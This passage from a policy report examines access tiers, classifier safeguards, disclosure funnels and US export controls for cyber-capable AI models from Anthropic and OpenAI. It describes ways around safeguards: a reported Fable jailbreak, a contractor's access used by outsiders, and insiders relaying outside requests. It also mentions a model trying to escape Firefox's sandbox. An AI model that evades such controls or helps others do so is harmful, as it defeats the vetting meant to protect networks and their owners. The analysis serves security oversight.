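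People without approval face the tightest limits. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its general models as conservative enough to "block most cyber work". However, since the release of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic has let everyone use Fable to search source code for flaws. The verification scheme therefore mainly controls later steps, such as proving that an attacker could use a flaw. Someone who steals a partner's login gains little extra help with finding flaws in source code, but much more with exploiting them.

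With Red Team Access, classifiers still block actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's trial of Opus 5.5, the model succeeded in 67.6 per cent of attempts without safeguards and about as often with the Red Team safeguards. The figure without safeguards also represents Specialized Access.

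The classifiers block few actions, which helps honest testers but means they would barely slow a dishonest one. Members may test only systems they have authority to test, but a classifier can't tell whether a network's owner agreed to an attack. If a Red Team user attacks a network without permission and avoids the blocked actions, the developer has to rely on its original vetting and on monitoring of the data it retains. The developer could also ask partners to register each target and the owner's permission before a test. Testing firms normally get that permission in writing, so the extra work would be modest, but a thief who stole the register would learn who was about to be tested.

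Anthropic warns approved users to expect refusals and classifier blocks even on work their tier allows, though it is trying to reduce these errors. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a drug company's security team may still trigger the biology filters if the software it is examining handles research on viruses.

When public models wrongly block legitimate work, more people need to apply for restricted access. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic rates the two models' safeguards as equally robust. If these results hold up in ordinary use, more defenders can do their work without having to prove their identity.

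### Serving customers

A partner that resells its access gives the model to customers the developer has not vetted. Anthropic therefore treats serving customers without separate approval for external use as a violation of the programme's terms and grounds for removal.

Anthropic's managed-service rules are meant to stop a criminal from hiring an approved testing firm to break into somebody else's network. The October version limited managed services to code and systems that the customer "owns or operates", so the firm had to find out whose network it was before starting. The firm's own staff also review the results, and they can question why a furniture shop wants a list of weaknesses in a bank's servers, which a classifier that sees only technical commands might not notice.

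To apply, the firm names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the service. In October it also had to confirm six security commitments and accept a separate partner agreement, according to Anthropic. Each service needs its own approval, so a firm with permission to test clients' websites can't start selling malware analysis until that is approved too.

A constrained product, such as a scanner that customers can start but not direct, carries a different risk because no employee reads each result before the customer gets it. Limiting such products to Defense Access, with data retention on, offsets some of this risk. Customers also cannot use Specialized Access through other companies' platforms, such as coding tools built on Claude.

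Many security companies do both internal and customer work. In the Console, they can separate the two by using one workspace with programme access and another without it. On a Team plan, access covers the whole organisation, so Anthropic tells them not to serve customers from that plan until they have approval for the service.

These rules work best against a partner that sells openly, since a product with a website and a price list is easy to find. Someone could also lend a login to a friend, though phishing-resistant methods make that harder because the friend often needs the physical key or the device. But an approved user at a partner could also take requests from a paying outsider, enter them through the approved account and device, and send back the answers.

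### Withdrawing access

Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw a partner's access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Partners have no copy of the model, so withdrawing access stops them from using it, though they keep any exploits it has already written.

The programme's page sets no notice period for suspensions. Suspending without notice is right for a stolen account, because a day's warning would give the thief another day of access. It is harsher on an honest partner whose penetration tests are mistaken for an attack, particularly during an emergency. The earlier version of the programme had a form for reporting or appealing against wrong decisions, including blocks on legitimate work. A developer could promise that a person will review appeals against suspensions within, say, 24 hours. The account could stay closed in the meantime,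 so the promise would not help a thief.

### The unauthorised access of April 2026

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the announcement, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord, where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web reports that the users supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

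One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes how the group used that person's access, and what it knew of Anthropic's past practices, to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The company had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment.

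The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access to the model, but it does not show how the group used it. The evidence that the group did no hacking is much weaker, because that claim came from Bloomberg's unnamed source (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The April reports appeared while Anthropic's investigation was still open, so they do not establish the contractor's exact role.

The group still had access when Bloomberg made the case public. Anthropic had therefore either failed to notice the intruders for two weeks or noticed them and not yet shut them out. Its reference to investigating "a report" suggests that it hadn't noticed. If the group really did avoid security work, classifiers that look for attacks would have had nothing to flag. To catch the group, Anthropic would have had to compare the people using the model with its list of approved users.

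Lindner told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" with so many people involved. He also said that China must already have got into the model. He gave no evidence for that, but his reasoning deserves some weight. If hobbyists could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence service with far more money and patience might have done so too, and it would have had no reason to make its access public.

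Anthropic tightened its requirements for partners in the following months. IDM reports that by June, each new Glasswing partner had to meet security requirements before it could use Mythos Preview. Under the current rules, a contractor working for a partner with Red Team Access would need a background check, a company account, a controlled device and a place on the team named in the application. An administrator would also have to add the contractor to the right workspace, so the contractor could not gain access just by knowing where to find the model.

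But this contractor worked with Anthropic, and the programme's requirements cover partners, not the developer's own suppliers. Phishing-resistant login wouldn't have stopped the group either if the contractor's login was valid, as seems likely. A developer that asks a power company to name its users and check their backgrounds should hold its own vendors to the same rules, and give their staff access only to the models they need.

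## Handling what partners find and measuring the results

A partner that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it without asking anybody. If the flaw is in open-source code, the partner has to convince the maintainers that it is real and then wait for them to fix it. Most published results concern open-source code because companies seldom reveal how many flaws they find in their private systems.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed repair

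The model first produces candidates, which are pieces of code that may be unsafe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how OpenAI handled candidates when it searched the Linux kernel in mid-October. One group of AI agents picked out the 7 per cent of the code that is relevant to security and reachable by a user with few privileges. A second group read that code and produced 2,308 candidates within 12 hours.

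Confirming a candidate flaw requires triggering it. OpenAI's agents tried each candidate on isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724, about 75 per cent, in 30 hours. Other agents then wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Reported exploits also need checking. In an early run the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned.

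The next job is to remove duplicates. OpenAI's 1,169 exploits covered 948 distinct flaws, of which 588 were previously unknown, according to a Fortune report cited in Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. Organisations that search the same code with similar models also tend to find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

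Severity ratings, from low to critical, determine which flaws people deal with first. Models seem to rate flaws too high. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers usually know better which code an attacker can reach, though a maintainer with a long queue has a reason to give a flaw a lower rating.

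Severity ratings also mean different things in different projects. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Firefox developers rate a bug as high-severity based on how it crashes, without building an exploit. One such bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser. OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws, by contrast, each came with a working exploit.

The finder then tells the maintainers privately. Anthropic follows the convention that the details become public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Until then it publishes only a hash of each finding, a string of characters calculated from the report. The string doesn't reveal the flaw, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the report.

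Secrecy about a flaw can break down before the repair is released, as it did in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of the internet. The foundation behind PHP had known of the fault since 2024 but couldn't find a way to exploit or repair it. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to exploit it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The repair required major changes to PHP's engine, and the maintainers planned to release it on 22 October. Word got out on 20 October, so they released it a day early, 71 days after the discovery. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post notes that the security company Wiz had also found the flaws independently.

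InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If so, a long embargo is risky because each extra week is another chance for a clue to become public. But a short embargo doesn't help if it ends before the repair is ready.

Maintainers don't control whether users install a repair. Website owners had to update PHP themselves, and those running version 8.1 or older had no official repair to install.

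### More reports than people can check

If a person needs two hours to check one candidate, the 2,308 candidates that OpenAI's agents produced in half a day would keep one reviewer busy for about two and a half years. Agents can do much of the checking, but OpenAI still had security researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything went to the kernel's maintainers.

Open-source projects have few people to receive such reports. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

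Maintainers first complained about low-quality AI reports, which led Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, to end the project's paid bug bounty in January 2026. Once the reports improved, maintainers complained that there were too many. The security inbox of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, grew from about nine messages a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

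Anthropic replied that it checks findings before sending them. Six outside security firms reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity and write the report. In May the company said that it sometimes skipped these checks at a maintainer's request. By 2 November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports sent, or 63 per cent, had gone out directly, with a warning that they may contain false positives, according to the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its open-source findings. The dashboard now lists maintainers' requests as only one of the reasons for skipping the checks. Anthropic does consider each project's existing load when deciding whom to contact.

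OpenAI made a stronger promise. In June it launched Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers manually review every security issue and help write the fix. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), without this review the project would add to maintainers' backlogs, because the models still produce many false positives. Trail of Bits has published warm comments from maintainers, several of whom contrast its reports with the AI-written ones they usually get. The firm chose which comments to publish, but they address a specific complaint, and a report with a tested patch takes a maintainer less time to handle than one without.

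The load seems to be easing in places. In November, Torvalds relayed that AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber new reports in one part of the Linux kernel, the Berkeley Packet Filter. He thought most other areas hadn't reached that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026). Linux has far more people to sort reports than most projects do.

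### Credits, donations and shared tools

Anthropic's opening commitments favoured finding flaws over fixing them. It set aside up to $100 million for usage credits, which pay for running the model, but only $4 million for donations, which can pay people. Partners can use credits to write patches as well as to search for flaws, but credits don't give volunteers more time. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. By then it had partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers process bug reports.

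Anthropic also gave qualifying security teams the tools that it and its partners had built for Mythos Preview. These included software that maps a codebase, sends agents to scan it and sorts their findings. Cisco published the specification for its own system. Sharing tools saves partners from each building the same ones, though better scanning tools also produce more reports to handle.

OpenAI put more of its help into fixing flaws. Selected projects in Patch the Planet get credits, six months of ChatGPT Pro and a full week with a Trail of Bits engineer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two products that OpenAI added in November. Defense Factory traces a reported flaw through the code and drafts a patch for engineers to review, and Daybreak Red Team tests whether a patch blocks the exploit.

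In June, the software company Chainguard launched Athena, a coalition that pools findings, many of them from members of Glasswing and Daybreak. It merges duplicates and prepares repairs before the flaws become public. At launch it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026). Its first coordinated disclosures were still about a month away, so at that point the patches mainly protected members, who get repaired versions early. For organisations that can't patch quickly, Athena's partners also block attacks at the network level. This may help a hospital whose old equipment can't be patched.

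### Glasswing's results

The best-known figure, which Anthropic published on 22 May and repeated in June, is that Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their first month. Anthropic did not state in either announcement how many of those flaws partners had confirmed or repaired. Some partners gave partial results. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

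Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects has a much fuller record. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, almost all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 per cent) to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had disclosed 530 high or critical flaws, including some unreviewed ones, and maintainers had patched 75 of these (14 per cent).

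The security writer Bruce Schneier was unimpressed. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move", noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had a fair answer on the details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It also replied that the 90 days had barely begun, which the later figures can test. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first totals for all severities, and the dashboard gives the latest:

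| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share doubled. Over those 164 days, the total number of reports rose by about 21 a day and the total number of patches by about 3. Garrity quotes a dashboard total of 421 patches from around the end of August, which implies that patching was no faster in the autumn than in the summer. If maintainers can handle only about three of Anthropic's reports a day, sending more mostly adds to the backlog.

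These totals are rough. Anthropic may miss repairs that maintainers don't announce, which would make the record look worse than it is. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many reports in November because they duplicated its other findings, so maintainers had received more reports than the table shows. Garrity also found that the ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421. He doubted the high rate of confirmed findings partly because Anthropic had withdrawn more entries than maintainers had fixed, but this is weak evidence because an entry also counts as withdrawn if Anthropic edits and refiles it. However, the 94.2 per cent rate that the outside firms had reached by November does include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, and at curl, five reported findings yielded one vulnerability.

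Companies that fix their own code move faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they didn't have to rely on volunteers or go through coordinated disclosure.

### Firefox and its successive models

Mozilla has given the most detailed account of any organisation that tested Mythos Preview. It first used Claude Opus 4.6 and built a system in which many copies of the model each searched one file and had to produce a test that triggered any bug they found. Mozilla then connected this system to its ordinary process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and shipping fixes. When Mythos Preview arrived, the developers only had to swap the model.

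Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, of which 180 were high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. That was more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, so a project with two volunteers couldn't do the same. The model also repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that earlier researchers had used, but failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

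Later models kept finding more flaws in Firefox. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said in November that each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs", yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found, Help Net Security reports. The same month, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity Firefox flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of OpenAI's findings by the time the model launched, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

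A partner that fixes every flaw one model finds is safe only from attackers using that model or a weaker one. The head start begins again with each stronger model, so a partner needs a repair process it can keep running.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's largest numbers are the hardest to interpret. By June its scanning tool, Codex Security, had covered more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the tool had automatically classified more than 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI didn't give the total number of findings, so readers can't calculate a fix rate from either figure, and the larger one depends on the tool's own classification.

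Patch the Planet publishes totals against which its accepted fixes can be measured. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that engineers submitted 64 proposed code changes in the first week, of which maintainers accepted 37. A later running tally covers 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases. Engineers had written patches for 679 of them (33 per cent), and maintainers had accepted 472 (23 per cent). The real rate is somewhat higher because the total includes reports that triage showed did not need a repair.

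That is nearly twice Anthropic's 12 per cent, and the most likely reason is that the reports came with finished patches. But the two figures aren't directly comparable. Projects in Patch the Planet had agreed to take part, whereas Anthropic sent many of its reports unasked. Trail of Bits also counts a repair when maintainers accept it into the code, while Anthropic counts it on its dashboard when they release it.

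The kernel search is the clearest example of flaws being found faster than they were fixed. With the same search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber produced them for 948, at a cost of $1.21 million. Ten days after the search began, Linux developers had patched 61 of the 948 (6 per cent) and were preparing patches for another 43. Other people may already have reported some of the 61. Even so, patching 61 kernel flaws in ten days is fast. By then OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious flaws, as the maintainers had suggested.

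### A funnel from found to installed

For every 1,000 candidates in Anthropic's November record, the company had reported 134 and maintainers had patched 17. Most of the other candidates were still waiting for somebody to check them. The calculation below removes that wait and takes a favourable published rate for each step where one exists:

| Step | Rate | Basis | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
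| Candidates | | | 1,000 |
| Real | 94.2% | Published: outside firms' reviews for Anthropic | 942 |
| Distinct | 81% | Published: OpenAI's kernel search, 948 of 1,169 | 763 |
| Reported to maintainers | 100% | **Assumed** | 763 |
| Patched | 23% | Published: Trail of Bits, 472 of 2,055 | 175 |
| Installed on a given computer | 80% | **Assumed** | 140 |

Even on these terms, a typical computer gets repairs for about one candidate in seven. If only 75 per cent of candidates are real, which is the share OpenAI could reproduce in the kernel, the result falls to about 112. The published rates come from different software and different models, so the total is only an illustration.

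Patching has the most room for improvement. The result would rise from 140 to about 610 if maintainers patched everything they received, but only to 175 if every computer installed every available patch. The patching rate should also rise over time, because many of the reports it is based on are recent. Nobody has published an installation rate for these patches, and Anthropic warns that "patched" doesn't mean widely installed.

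### What would show that a programme works

The number of flaws found depends on the model and the state of the software. It can rise because a partner is working hard or because its code was bad to begin with. A programme works if attackers succeed less often against its partners, or if partners install fixes faster than similar organisations outside the programme.

There are two encouraging anecdotes about preventing attacks. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers attack popular software for prizes, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody broke into it. The five teams had presumably built their attacks on that flaw, so the patch probably disabled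 several real exploits. However, OpenAI found the flaw during a safety test, not through a partner.

Google's threat researchers reported in October that the number of flaws disclosed each month had more than doubled since January, and that the number attackers were exploiting had risen similarly, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. These figures combine partners and outsiders, so they can't show whether partners did better. But they are evidence against any claim that the programmes had made software users in general safer by the autumn.

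Mozilla's 423 repairs in a month are strong evidence that a well-staffed organisation can fix far more flaws than it used to, and Oracle says it is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But these results compare each organisation only with its own past, not with one outside the programme, which could by then have been using a good public model.

Anthropic's second group of partners joined about two months after the first, so during those two months the company could have compared a software vendor in the first group with a similar one in the second. The useful measure would be the number of days from a flaw's discovery to its repair on most customers' machines.

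Counting breaches over the same period would have shown little about whether the programme worked. Suppose that one such organisation in ten suffers a serious breach through a software flaw each year. Fifty partners would then have about 0.8 breaches in two months on average, and a programme that prevented half of them would reduce this to 0.4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing partners with outsiders would also understate the benefit, because outsiders install the partners' repairs too.

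A developer could measure the results more quickly by using an open-weight model of the kind attackers are likely to use. The developer would run the model on two versions of a partner's software, one from before the programme and one from six months later, with the same budget for each, and count the working exploits it produces. Partners would need to agree, and a partner with poor results would want them kept private, but the developer could still publish combined totals.

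## Getting approval from the US government

In April 2026, Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview. By late June, its successor, Mythos 5, was available only to organisations on a list attached to a letter from the US commerce secretary. The government had first raised objections in private, then imposed export controls that lasted 18 days.

### Objections and delays before June

In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the opposition to concerns about security and computing capacity, citing an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government, according to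 Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). About five weeks later, Anthropic announced roughly 150 new members, about twice as many as the White House had opposed. It is unclear from the reports whether officials had agreed to the longer list or Anthropic went ahead without their agreement.

Anthropic had expected to give British banks access to its Mythos model in April, but on 29 May Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said they still had none. He said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but the plan was "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). Bailey supervises the banks that wanted the model, so he is well placed to confirm the delay, but his account of its cause is weaker because he also said he couldn't explain why the process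 differed from one company to another.

Within about a week, OpenAI gave nine large British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, according to FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*. Washington therefore wasn't keeping every advanced security model from foreign banks. Officials may have thought Mythos was more dangerous or trusted Anthropic less. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

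### The directive of 12 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to a clause quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

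Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under other laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, three days after Mythos 5 and Fable 5 launched. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026), the letter required an "individually-validated license" before any export of the two models and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

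The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule in US export law. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign engineers at American partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice. A business account normally shows a user's employer and email address, which don't reveal nationality. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

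Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. It had received only verbal evidence, and described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration said Amazon had raised the jailbreak and Anthropic hadn't taken it seriously. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the evidence isn't public.

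A jailbreak of Fable could give any customer abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted partners, which would explain suspending Fable. Mythos users already had those abilities with permission, so to justify suspending Mythos the government needed its other stated ground, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models. Lutnick named this risk in his letter, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The risk was plausible, since hobbyists had got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

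### The legal basis

The directive was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to impose a licence requirement on one company without first making a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries.

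Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on such controls, found three steps without precedent:

- **The model as technology.** An earlier rule had covered a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. The letter covered the model itself.
- **Access as export.** Anthropic's customers use the model remotely and never receive a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that the power may not exist yet.
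- **Worldwide reach.** The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person, including a nurse in Toronto.

The second point seems the most serious for partner programmes, because they all rely on remote access. If the department's new reading is correct, the department would only have to send a letter to stop any American developer from serving a foreign partner.

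An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### From shutdown to partial return

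Britain asked for an exemption within days. Washington answered "zero chance", Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An attachment, Annex A, listed the institutions, and Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time". Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use the model again. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but neither Axios nor Semafor could report what had changed.

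The third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

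| Period | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Vetted partners | On general sale |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 to 30 June | More than 100 approved US institutions | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| From 1 July | No licence needed, but Anthropic coordinates new partners with the government | On general sale worldwide |

Foreign institutions got Fable back on 1 July, but most still couldn't use Mythos. On 14 July, Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the local operations of American lenders. The chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks said the big lenders had no date for access. Anthropic said it had begun to supply organisations abroad. Although the law no longer required a licence, the company said it was coordinating with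 the US government to add more.

### Who reviews partners now

In July, CNBC reported that the government would have to approve the partner lists of both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports both this claim and a White House official's denial that the government "provides approvals for AI releases". CNBC's source expected officials to use Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. That detail is doubtful because the law firm K&L Gates concluded in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that Gold Eagle was voluntary and did not change the separate process for advanced models.

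On 4 August, officials showed companies a framework for that separate process, in which the government would review models before release. The government doesn't plan to publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log who used it. The people who described the framework to Axios couldn't say how the government would choose trusted partners, or whether foreign governments would qualify.

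Under a rule made public in October, Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access, the highest tier of its programme, "in collaboration with the US government". It describes no such review for the two lower tiers, so a British bank can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos, without the joint review. The exemption for former Glasswing members covered the models then available, so a later model might require approval. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, "both in the US and internationally". It hasn't explained who decides if it and the government disagree.

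OpenAI went through a similar review in June. It initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) makes a stronger claim than OpenAI did, reporting that the administration had to approve these customers. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". For joining Daybreak, OpenAI describes only its own checks and Persona's, so the evidence that the government still approves Daybreak's partners is the July report, which the White House disputed.

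The record includes government testing of Google's models but no government review of its partners. In May, Google agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before release, which is evaluator access. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also commented on a draft of the August framework, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The July report named only OpenAI's and Anthropic's partner lists.

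### The case for government approval

A government may know things about an applicant that a developer can't find out. Anthropic can check a company's registration and its testers' certificates, but an intelligence agency may know that a foreign intelligence service controls the company or has already broken into its network. Semafor reports that US officials were worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider. A government review could catch this kind of risk, but officials haven't published their evidence, so it's unclear whether the risk was real in this case.

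Misuse of these models could also hurt people who have no contract with the developer. A company that gains customers and publicity from a larger programme has a reason to underestimate that danger, while a government can weigh it for everyone exposed. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its statement on the June directive, it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

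A common standard could also stop an applicant rejected by one developer from turning to another. But government involvement hasn't yet produced a common standard. British banks, for example, could use OpenAI's model while they waited for Anthropic's. The August framework also excludes open models.

### The case against it

The government has published no standard that rejected organisations can appeal to. After the June approvals, John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked", according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Some secrecy is reasonable, since explaining why an agency distrusts a company might expose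 an informant. But the government could publish its criteria and a deadline for decisions without revealing the evidence in any one case.

Secret criteria also make it easier for officials to punish a company for unrelated reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the executive order a step in the right direction. But he told SecurityWeek that the broad discretion it gives officials could let them "weaponize" the process against companies they are clashing with, such as Anthropic. That suspicion is understandable given the earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but this doesn't prove that the dispute caused the June directive.

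Approved American institutions lost access to Mythos without warning for two weeks, about 8 per cent of a six-month head start. A partner halfway through testing a repair would have had to wait or finish with a weaker model. The interruption affected defenders but not criminals using open-weight models.

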